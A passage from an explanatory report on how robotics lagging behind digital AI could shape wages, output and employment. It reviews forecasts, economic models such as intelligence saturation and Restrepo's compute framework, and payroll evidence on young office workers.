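The scenarios may also have left out the most sceptical view. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objects in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panel's baseline scenario already included contested predictions. The contributor cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who thinks a general-purpose household humanoid is about a decade away.

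Experts have recently underestimated digital AI. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), and AI did so in 2026. Forecasts about robots have been wrong in both directions. Moravec and Lee expected robots too early, while Holson expected his hardest household challenges to take far longer than they did. Older surveys are less useful because many asked about robots and software together. In 2014, for example, 2,551 experts split over whether the two would displace more jobs than they created by 2025 (Frick 2014, *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*).

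Forecasts of robot prices have shifted towards a shorter delay. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 at 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026. Such a robot could still be too unreliable to replace anyone.

### Signs that the gap is closing

Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots factories make. She would also like someone to track whether the number of people needed to keep AI systems running, from miners to chip-factory staff, is falling. Lee would watch the cost of humanoids and how easily owners can repair them. If companies mostly buy specialised machines and hire people for the remaining 1% to 5% of each job, he would take this as a sign that human workers will stay essential.

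Humanoid shipments alone can mislead, because many of the robots go to entertainment and research. Repeat orders from warehouses and factories would be better evidence, especially if the buyers also reported how many robots one person supervises and how often the robots' hands need replacing. Production of reducers, the gears used in robot joints, could give an earlier warning, since makers have to secure them before building millions of robots. Independent trials in homes and workplaces that the developer didn't choose would show whether the robots' skills carry over to new places.

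Researchers could use teleoperation to test the disagreement between Cotra and Lee directly. They could give skilled operators the best available robots and time them on ordinary jobs, such as cleaning a hotel bathroom or wiring a socket. If the operators worked almost as fast as they do with their own hands, software would be the main thing missing, and the delay could shorten quickly. If they were slow or kept dropping things, robots would need better bodies as well.

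## What happens to pay and output if thinking is automated before manual work?

While robots trail digital AI, thinking gets cheaper and physical work stays scarce. Economists who model this disagree about the result. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes scenarios in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AI that can do most work. Much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about how well cheap thinking can substitute for physical work and whether the supply of robots, tools and manual labour can grow.

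### Why output could hit a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The intelligence sector does the digital tasks and the physical sector does the embodied ones, among which they count classroom teaching. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, which is AI in the intelligence sector and tools, vehicles and buildings in the physical one. Total output depends on both:

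Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is physical output and I is intelligence output. The weight τ (tau), between 0 and 1, sets how important the physical sector is. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one kind of output replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ makes the two kinds of output complements and a ρ between 0 and 1 makes them substitutes.

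Suppose ρ = −1, which means an elasticity of 0.5, and τ = 0.5. Physical output stays at 1 while AI multiplies intelligence output. The formula then simplifies to Y = 2I/(I + 1). If competitive markets pay each sector for what it adds, income divides like this:

| Intelligence output | Total output | Income of the physical sector | Income of the intelligence sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
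| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 |

Total output in the example never exceeds 2, however much intelligence the economy adds. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. They compare it to baseball, where even a batter with a perfect brain can't hit a ball that is out of reach. The intelligence sector produces 100 times as much as before but earns a twenty-fifth of its old income, because buyers pay little for more of something that is no longer scarce.

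The ceiling depends on the weights. With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values (τ = 0.2 and an elasticity of 0.6), it is about 11 times physical output. It rises in proportion to physical output, so intelligence saturation limits growth to the rate at which the physical economy can expand. American capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, but the robot factories in the previous section could multiply much faster.

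### Why pay could rise and then fall

In this model, pay equals what one more worker adds to total output. When AI takes over intelligence tasks, the people who did them move to physical jobs. Total output rises, which makes physical work more valuable. A cook's work, for example, is worth more in a restaurant with better marketing and cheaper ingredients. But the stock of tools is fixed in the short run, so the newcomers have to share it. If a cleaning firm doubles its staff without buying more floor polishers, each new cleaner adds less than the last. Adding tools and buildings takes time. Körding and Marinescu note in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average.

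With the baseline values, pay rises whenever output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. Solving the equations with those values gives the following path, with output and pay both starting at 1:

| Intelligence tasks done by AI | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9 | 1.34 | 29% |
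| 50% | 71% | 4.6 | 1.31 | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 1.16 | 18% |
| All | 100% | 5.8 | 1.07 | 16% |

By the time AI does about 30% of intelligence tasks, output has nearly quadrupled and the number of physical workers has risen 3.3-fold, so pay is up by a third. As AI takes over the rest of those tasks, output grows by less than half while the physical workforce grows by two-thirds, so pay loses most of its gain.

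Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises, as in the earlier bakery example. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the conditions for this in a simpler model where workers and AI combine with ordinary capital. AI reduces labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above 1. It reduces pay only if that elasticity is above 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is a third, any elasticity between 1 and 3 gives workers higher pay but a smaller share of income.

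Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline values, the weight of the physical sector and the weight of tools within it, "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory", and they don't present the rise and fall in pay as a forecast. When they raise the physical sector's weight from 0.20 to 0.35, pay never falls. Doubling the stock of tools makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher.

The baseline also fits the present economy poorly. Kording and Marinescu guess that older software had taken over about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. At 14%, their equations put 47% of workers in physical jobs, but the American share they measure is about 30%.

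### What changes if AI keeps growing?

In the baseline, AI spreads to more tasks but the total amount of AI stays fixed, which is hard to reconcile with how fast companies are adding chips. Kording and Marinescu therefore also run simulations in which AI takes over every intelligence task within five years and AI capital grows throughout.

If AI capital doubles every six months, pay rises quickly and then levels off. It doesn't fall in between because the extra output outweighs the crowding. In the equations, pay can't exceed about 7.4 times its starting level as long as the stock of tools stays the same. If AI capital doubles every 24 months, pay rises more slowly but still doesn't fall.

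The result changes if the two sectors are substitutes. With an elasticity of 1.33 and AI capital doubling every 24 months, pay falls before AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks, then slowly recovers and can grow without limit. Pay falls because AI also competes with the jobs that displaced workers move into. For example, if video lessons can replace evening classes, the AI that pushes people out of office work also reduces the demand for teachers. Easier substitution still raises total output, so a country could get richer faster while its workers' pay falls.

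A reader of Kording's *Intelligence saturation* objected that falling prices matter as well as wages, since AI takes over an industry by being cheaper. The model partly accounts for this because it measures pay in units of its single final good, so pay means purchasing power. But with only one good, it can't capture differences in what households buy. Someone who spends most of their income on rent and child care gains little from cheap software.

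### Can cheap thinking replace physical work?

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence output. Kording and Marinescu take a value of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. The analogy is loose, because much factory labour is physical. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses an assumed value of 1.20 between a cluster of routine work with robots and a cluster of cognitive work with AI, which makes the two clusters substitutes.

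In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, where the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.6, pay ends slightly above its starting level once AI does every intelligence task. If the elasticity is 0.9, pay ends more than a third below its starting level, even though the sectors are still complements.

Kording and Marinescu offer indirect evidence that thinking and manual work are complements. The cost of computing halved roughly every two years for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. Research productivity has fallen by 8% to 10% a year, so each researcher adds less to growth than before. Both findings are compatible with manual work limiting growth, but a shortage of human thinking may also explain them, because computers before the current AI systems needed people to use them.

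### What if displaced workers can't change jobs?

Kording and Marinescu's model assumes that everyone moves to a physical job immediately and can do it as well as anybody else. In reality, an accountant can't become an electrician in a week. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, includes two extreme cases, one in which workers move freely to tasks that AI can't yet do, and one in which they never move and leave the labour force when AI takes over their task. Epoch AI describes neither case as realistic.

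GATE combines tasks with the same type of formula as before. Suppose ρ = −1, AI does half the tasks, and AI is so abundant that those tasks no longer limit output. If workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets twice as many people, and the economy's effective labour input quadruples. If nobody can move, it only doubles.

GATE doesn't calculate wages, but extending the example shows who gains from barriers between jobs. Assume that output is proportional to effective labour to the power 0.6, and that other capital and land don't change. If workers can move freely between jobs, everyone's pay rises to about 2.3 times its old level. If nobody can move, the half whose tasks aren't automated earn about three times as much as before, and the other half earn nothing. Electricians would therefore want barriers to entering their trade, which displaced accountants would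 oppose.

The difference also affects growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE's default settings, which allow free movement between tasks, give growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then blocked all movement between tasks, made investors unsure how far automation could go and reduced the returns to AI research. With these changes, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Because they made the changes together, the figures don't show how much of the slowdown comes from workers being unable to change jobs.

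Potlogea and Ho themselves consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE leaves out robotics and doesn't separate manual from cognitive tasks, so it doesn't model robots lagging behind digital AI. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.61, is almost the same as Kording and Marinescu's 0.6. The results differ so much mainly because GATE lets AI eventually take over every kind of task and lets capital accumulate, while Kording and Marinescu hold physical inputs fixed. Choosing between the models therefore requires a judgment about how quickly the physical economy can grow.

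### What if machines eventually do the physical work too?

Kording and Marinescu assume that machines can't profitably replace manual workers. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic on economic questions, drops that assumption in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) and reaches the opposite result for the long run. He assumes that AI becomes able to do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines. In that case, "compute" means computing and energy together.

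Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while everything else grows. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose AI designed buildings and only people wired them. As compute grew, designs would pile up while the amount of wiring stayed the same, and builders would gain more by using some of the compute to run wiring robots than to produce more designs. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. People can still do this work alongside the machines, but the economy no longer depends on their labor.

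Once that happens, and if all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose ten workers each save five units of compute, and a unit produces $2 of output. With 1,000 units of compute, output is $2,100. Each worker earns $10, and labour's share is 4.8%. With 10,000 units, output is $20,100. Each worker still earns $10, but labour's share is 0.5%. Workers gain nothing from further growth unless they also own some of the compute.

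This doesn't settle whether pay would be high or low. Restrepo puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while Erdil's range, given earlier, was 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. *GATE* puts an Nvidia H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a price of roughly $40,000, or about $1.50 an hour if it runs nonstop for three years. Across both ranges, replacing a worker would cost anywhere from 15 cents to $1,500 an hour, not counting electricity or a robot body. Future chip prices would change these figures.

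Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up below their level before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so employers outside it must pay them at least as much. But he points out that the argument fails if the zone needs land, energy or other scarce inputs that are also in demand in the AI economy.

*Wages under superintelligence* develops that objection. If AI gets more out of every machine than people do, its owners can outbid people for machines. For a builder who rents an excavator, the rent would rise until only AI-run firms could afford it, and the builder might then earn only what a person can without machines. In Kording and Marinescu's model, physical workers also depend on scarce tools, which is why their pay can end up lower than it started.

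#### Losing the premium

Restrepo's account of the transition is more relevant to the robot lag than his end point. Workers who do a bottleneck task that machines can't yet do earn a premium, because nobody can copy their skill. When a shortage of compute is what limits automation, AI takes over gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, automation comes in jumps, and workers' pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

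The robot lag could end suddenly or gradually. If software is the main obstacle, plumbers might see their pay rise for years and then lose those gains soon after a breakthrough. If the main obstacle is a shortage of robot bodies, they would have longer to adjust.

### Could manual work protect workers for good?

Marc Bara of the ESADE business school in Barcelona argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) that the difficulty of automating physical work could keep labour's share of income above zero permanently. He keeps Restrepo's framework but assumes that physical tasks are far more expensive to automate than cognitive ones, and sometimes impossible. He also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the two kinds of work. In his model, if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, workers keep a fixed share of income however much compute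 there is. They also keep some physical work if compute stops growing before there is enough to replace them.

Bara illustrates this with an economy in which cognitive and physical work each account for half of income. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. Compute starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years, which cuts labour's share of income from 100% to 50%. It takes over physical work after 92 years, which cuts labour's share to zero.

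The 92-year estimate is unreliable. Physical work in the example needs 10³⁰ operations a year, 100 million times the starting amount, so the date depends almost entirely on how fast compute grows. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the wait would be 20 years.

The example also has a mistake in its units. Bara's introduction gives the world's computing capacity as 10²² operations a second, but the example uses 10²² a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example should start with about 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, already a third of what physical work requires. Even at Bara's growth rate, machines would then take over physical work in about six years, and cognitive work would be automated from the start.

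Another of Bara's assumptions makes the wait too short. The example has a billion hours of labour a year, which is only about 500,000 full-time workers. The table shows what happens when the figures change:

| Version of the example | Years until machines can do all the physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 20 |
| Corrected units | 6 |
| Corrected units, compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 1 |
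| Corrected units, a billion workers | 44 |
| Corrected units, a billion workers, compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 10 |

None of these is a forecast. The example counts only compute, and robots are also short of data, reliable hands and factories. Bara's estimate of the compute needed for physical tasks covers a thousandfold range, or about seven and a half years of growth at the faster rate.

The theorem still holds after these corrections because it doesn't depend on the dates. But it requires a physical task that machines can never do, and robots' difficulty with physical tasks doesn't show that one exists. If a task is merely expensive to automate, machines will still take it over once compute has grown enough.

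The workers' share also stays fixed only if the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is exactly 1. If people alone do the physical work, then as cognitive output grows, their share rises towards 100% if the two kinds of work are complements and falls towards zero if they are substitutes.

A task could protect labour's share for good only if it were both essential and permanently human. Customers might always want a human nurse or a live musician, but Restrepo would reply that the economy can keep growing without more of either. On his account, pay in such jobs can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Kording and Marinescu suggest that regulation could also reserve some work for humans. Their model would then apply to whatever work remained human, physical or not.

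### Who would gain from scarce physical work?

Skilled manual workers are the most obvious winners. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) suggests skilled trades will become more valuable relative to mid-level office work, which would narrow the pay gap between them. The paper argues for this but doesn't measure it. Kording and Marinescu's model can't test the claim because it treats all workers as identical. The GATE example suggests that a trade gains most if newcomers can't enter it quickly. Cleaning and warehouse work are quicker to learn, so people leaving offices would crowd into them first.

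In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, rises in line with GDP for workers whose skills are specific to making final goods, and rises faster than GDP for those who help to produce AI. A hairdresser would probably belong to the second group until robots improve. An electrician who wires data centres helps to produce AI, so their pay could rise faster.

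Owners of equipment may gain more than the workers who use it. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, as AI becomes unlimited and the stock of tools stays fixed, nearly all income goes to the physical sector. Workers receive about 35% of it, and the owners of tools, vehicles and buildings about 65%. The owners of AI receive almost nothing because AI is no longer scarce. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, almost all income goes to the owners of compute in the long run.

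In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital such as robots and computer chips becomes the new bottleneck once AI can replace human thinking. AI's share of output may rise sharply for a time before this bottleneck takes hold. The size of the rise depends on how much existing equipment AI can operate, since an AI that can run today's lorries and machine tools doesn't have to wait for new ones.

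Land would stay scarce even after robots could do manual work. GATE includes an input that can't grow, which Epoch AI describes as land or natural resources, and gives it a constant share of output. If output rose fivefold, the income of this input's owners would too, without their producing anything more. An electrician who rents a home might therefore lose some of the higher pay to higher rent.

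## Which workers has AI affected first?

AI seems to have affected young people looking for a first office job before anyone else. Most people who already had office jobs have kept them, and construction workers have gained from the rush to build data centres. We would expect roughly this pattern while robots lag behind digital AI, but economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

### How researchers measure exposure

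Researchers estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by rating its tasks, by recording what people use AI for, or by comparing its tasks with the text of patents.

In their 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues rated work tasks by their exposure to language models. A task counts fully toward a job's exposure if a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and counts half if that would need extra software built around the model. If three of an insurance clerk's ten equal tasks count fully and four count half, the clerk's exposure is (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 50%. Ratings like these estimate what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

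AI companies have records of how people use their chatbots. In 2025 Handa and colleagues at Anthropic matched millions of conversations with Claude to the US government's list of work tasks. About 37% of the conversations concerned computing and mathematical occupations, and 0.1% concerned farming, fishing and forestry. In a similar study, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft used 200,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, to rank occupations. Interpreters and translators came near the top, and nursing assistants and phlebotomists, who draw blood, came near the bottom.

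These records classify conversations by task, not by the user's job. If a roofer asks Claude to write an invoice, the conversation counts as bookkeeping, so the figures may understate how much manual workers use AI.

### A reversal of the twentieth-century pattern

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, used patents to measure exposure to new technology over nearly two centuries. They had a language model search the web and describe the tasks of each occupation in the US census for each decade from 1850 to 2010. They then converted these descriptions and the patents of the same period into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A task counted as exposed if its numbers closely matched those of the new patents.

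Occupations whose tasks were more exposed to AI on average later lost workers relative to other occupations. But among occupations with the same average exposure, those with the exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. Automatic switching did nearly everything a telephone operator did, so demand for operators collapsed, whereas a program that files an economics professor's expense reports leaves the professor more time for research and teaching.

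Inventors respond to the labour market too, for example by designing machines to do work that has become expensive. To separate cause from effect, Liu and colleagues looked at breakthroughs in one field that later led to inventions in another. Early in the twentieth century, for example, railway breakthroughs led to improvements in other vehicles. Patent records still omit unpatented inventions, and the language model's output may reflect modern ideas of a job rather than nineteenth-century ones.

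Over the twentieth century, technology raised relative demand for occupations that needed more education, paid better and employed more women, mainly by replacing manual work. Cognitive work gained from new technology until about the 1960s, when computers began to replace some of it. The exposure of interpersonal tasks to new technology had no consistent link with employment in any period.

Liu and colleagues then built a model in which AI replaces cognitive tasks that require little experience, and used it to project how employment in different occupations would change over roughly the next decade. The first three rows of this table compare each group with mid-wage occupations, such as those in transport and manufacturing. The last two compare the top fifth of occupations with the bottom fifth.

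| Group | Relative change per year | Same, using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | Relative change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.59% | −1.05% | −5.7% |
| Professionals and sales staff | −0.29% | −0.82% | −2.9% |
| Clerks and technicians | −0.85% | −1.12% | −8.2% |
| Occupations needing the most education | −0.65% | −1.21% | −6.3% |
| Occupations with the largest share of women | −0.53% | −0.56% | −5.2% |

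The last column compounds the first column of figures. All of these are relative changes. If mid-wage employment stayed the same for a decade, clerical and technical employment would fall by about 8%. If mid-wage employment fell by 10%, they would fall by about 17%. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) also notes that blue-collar jobs may become a larger share of all jobs without becoming more numerous.

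The changes are small partly because the model assumes that AI gets about 14% cheaper each year, as computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015. If the price instead fell 13-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the model would imply a much faster shift. But the model doesn't allow AI to create new kinds of task, which could increase demand for some of the occupations that lose ground here.

The projection also depends on robots continuing to lag. In a comment published with Liu and colleagues' study, Harvard Business School economist William Kerr accepts that AI on its own mostly threatens well-paid occupations. But past robots mostly replaced tasks done by people in the lower half of the pay scale, and companies are investing heavily in combining robots with AI. If they succeed, Kerr writes, "all bets are off" about which occupations are most at risk.

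Kerr doubts that anyone can forecast such effects from lists of tasks. In the mid-2000s he would have bet that hiring people online for office work would change employment far more than smartphone taxi services. But by late 2025 investors valued Uber at $208 billion and Upwork, a marketplace for online freelancers, at $2.1 billion.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records provide the most detailed evidence of what has happened to workers since chatbots arrived. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, an American payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

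Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed group, so AI hasn't caused mass job losses there. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore employ about 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

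This gap emerged because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not where they mostly work with Claude. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where working with Claude was more common. The results were similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's newer data, up to April 2026.

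They suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and courses more easily than knowledge they pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly the first kind. Liu and colleagues expected the opposite age pattern because young people can learn new skills more easily than older people, but that advantage only helps those who get hired.

Older workers may still suffer more when they do lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

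#### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and payroll evidence gives little support to the idea that higher interest rates caused this instead of AI. Central banks raised rates sharply in 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. This could explain the gap if exposed occupations are concentrated in industries that depend on borrowing. But adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, and it kept growing long after rates peaked.

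Adjusting for education makes more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18 points shrink to 9. When they also adjust for interest rates and working from home, 8 points remain, which could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be harming graduates because it does what they learned at university, and in that case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

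The timing also raises doubt about AI's role. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found a similar fall in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so it can't explain any fall that began earlier. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, but they were roughly back to their earlier positions by November 2022. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records, which cover relatively few small firms.

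The best-known evidence against large effects comes from Denmark. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but the effects on pay and hours were close to zero.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who already had jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little change for established workers, as well as little change in basic pay. The Danish surveys also date from late 2023 and 2024, before agents that can work on a project for hours became common, and the American gap has widened since.

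### Missing office jobs and new building sites

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the actual number at about 31.9 million, so the shortfall is 4–5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

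The missing workers are people employers never hired, not people they laid off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, that share hardly changed.

The 1.5 million figure isn't an estimate of jobs lost to AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may have contributed. White-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much office work. The figure also depends on the assumed trend, and assuming slower growth in office employment after 2019 would give fewer missing jobs.

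Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This Goldman Sachs count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's model, which tries to include such losses and subtract job gains, put the net loss in June at about 11,000 jobs a month in industries that AI affects.

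Company statements are an unreliable guide to the trend in AI job losses. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Monthly totals can swing because of a few large announcements, and employers can choose whether to blame AI, weak sales or an earlier mistake. Goldman economist Sarah Dong sees AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an October Goldman memo that found the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

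October's quiet may not last. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that firms have tended to delay layoffs due to automation until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, several years of these layoffs would come at once in the next recession, and economists would struggle to separate AI's effect from that of falling sales.

AI has created work in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment related to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June estimate. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, but contractors in specialised trades for non-residential buildings added 8,800.

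It makes more sense to compare the 319,000 extra construction jobs with the 1.5 million missing office jobs than with the 208,000 layoffs, since the two jobs figures are both estimated gaps from a trend. The layoffs figure counts announcements, so we can't subtract it from the construction jobs to get a net gain. Even if every extra construction job had gone to someone who would otherwise have worked in an office, those jobs would have made up only about a fifth of the office shortfall. Many of them will also end when the data centres are finished.

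### Simple tasks, expert tasks and pay

Exposure measures add up tasks without distinguishing the ones that require expertise. The MIT economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that this distinction matters a great deal for pay. If a machine takes over the simple tasks in an occupation, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people can do it, so employment falls and pay rises. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises and pay falls.

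After 1980, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as data entry and arithmetic but kept those that required judgment. Their pay rose, while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost many of their more skilled tasks, such as keeping track of stock, and were left with more of the physical handling. The number of inventory clerks grew, but their pay fell.

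AI's effect on plumbers depends on which tasks it does. If it only writes quotes and chases unpaid invoices, plumbers spend more of their day on skilled work and the trade is no easier to enter. But if it diagnoses faults through a phone camera and explains repairs step by step, someone with a few weeks' training could do jobs that used to require years of experience. More people could then work as plumbers, and experienced ones would lose some of their advantage. Digital AI could therefore lower pay in a trade long before robots can do the physical work, and a measure based only on the trade's physical tasks wouldn't show that risk.

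Among office workers, AI seems to have taken over simple tasks that firms used to give to juniors. When this happens, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts fewer jobs and higher pay for those who remain. The fall in junior hiring fits the prediction, but payroll records show hardly any change in basic pay in exposed occupations.

### Do office workers move into the trades?

So far there is little sign that many displaced office workers are taking manual jobs and increasing competition for them, though economic models often assume this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how likely workers were to switch between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

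People starting their careers may be adjusting more. Young workers' employment grew in less exposed occupations, which made up for most of the fall in exposed ones and left their total employment about 2% lower than in November 2022. But less exposed occupations include care and kitchen work as well as the trades, so we can't tell from this how many became electricians.

Interest in the trades began to grow before AI could do much office work. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, enrolment at American community colleges with a vocational focus rose 16% in 2023. ADP found that median pay for new construction workers rose 5.1% that year, compared with 2.7% for new staff in professional services. A shortage of tradespeople, the cost of a degree and recovery from the pandemic could explain both increases. To attribute them to AI, we would want to see enrolment rising fastest where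 office hiring has fallen most.

Moving into a trade is also harder for someone in mid-career than for a school leaver. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to find a different kind of job over the next decade, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of jobs in growing occupations require a credential or certificate, and construction is one of the main areas of growth.

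The McKinsey team expects more than 70% of job losses to fall in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail, and transport and logistics. Liu and colleagues, however, expect transport workers to gain ground relative to managers. The forecasts differ partly because McKinsey's includes all automation and wider economic trends, while Liu and colleagues consider AI that replaces only cognitive work. If robots lag for a long time, warehouse and transport jobs should decline more slowly than McKinsey expects.

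Past declines in occupations suggest that most workers get by but earn less. Kerr cites a study of Swedish workers whose occupations shrank by at least a quarter between 1986 and 2013. Compared with similar people in other occupations, they worked about 2% fewer years and earned about 5% less over the period. Those who had started with the lowest pay in their occupation earned about 10% less. Those declines took decades, so faster automation could do more damage.

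### Countries that export office work

AI is holding back office employment in the United States but also creating construction work there, while countries that sell office services abroad, such as the Philippines, may see only the losses. About 1.8 million Filipinos work in call centres, back offices and similar businesses, mostly for foreign clients, according to the industry's 2024 figures. Customer service is among the fields where Goldman sees AI holding back American employment, and the same software can answer calls that American companies now send to Manila. Any resulting job losses there wouldn't appear in American layoff figures. Low wages give Filipino workers some protection, because software saves an employer less when it replaces a lower-paid worker. But they also leave those who lose their jobs with less to fall back on and make it harder to move to the United States for data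 centre construction work.

Jobs controlling machines remotely could replace some of this work. Kerr describes a Brazilian company, IONIC Health, that lets technicians operate hospital scanners from elsewhere, possibly from a cheaper country. The larger saving came from letting one technician run several scanners at once. The worker in Manila similarly watches about 50 shelf-stacking robots in Japan, so even a large robot industry might need far fewer people than the call centres do.

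## Does losing work to machines change how people vote?

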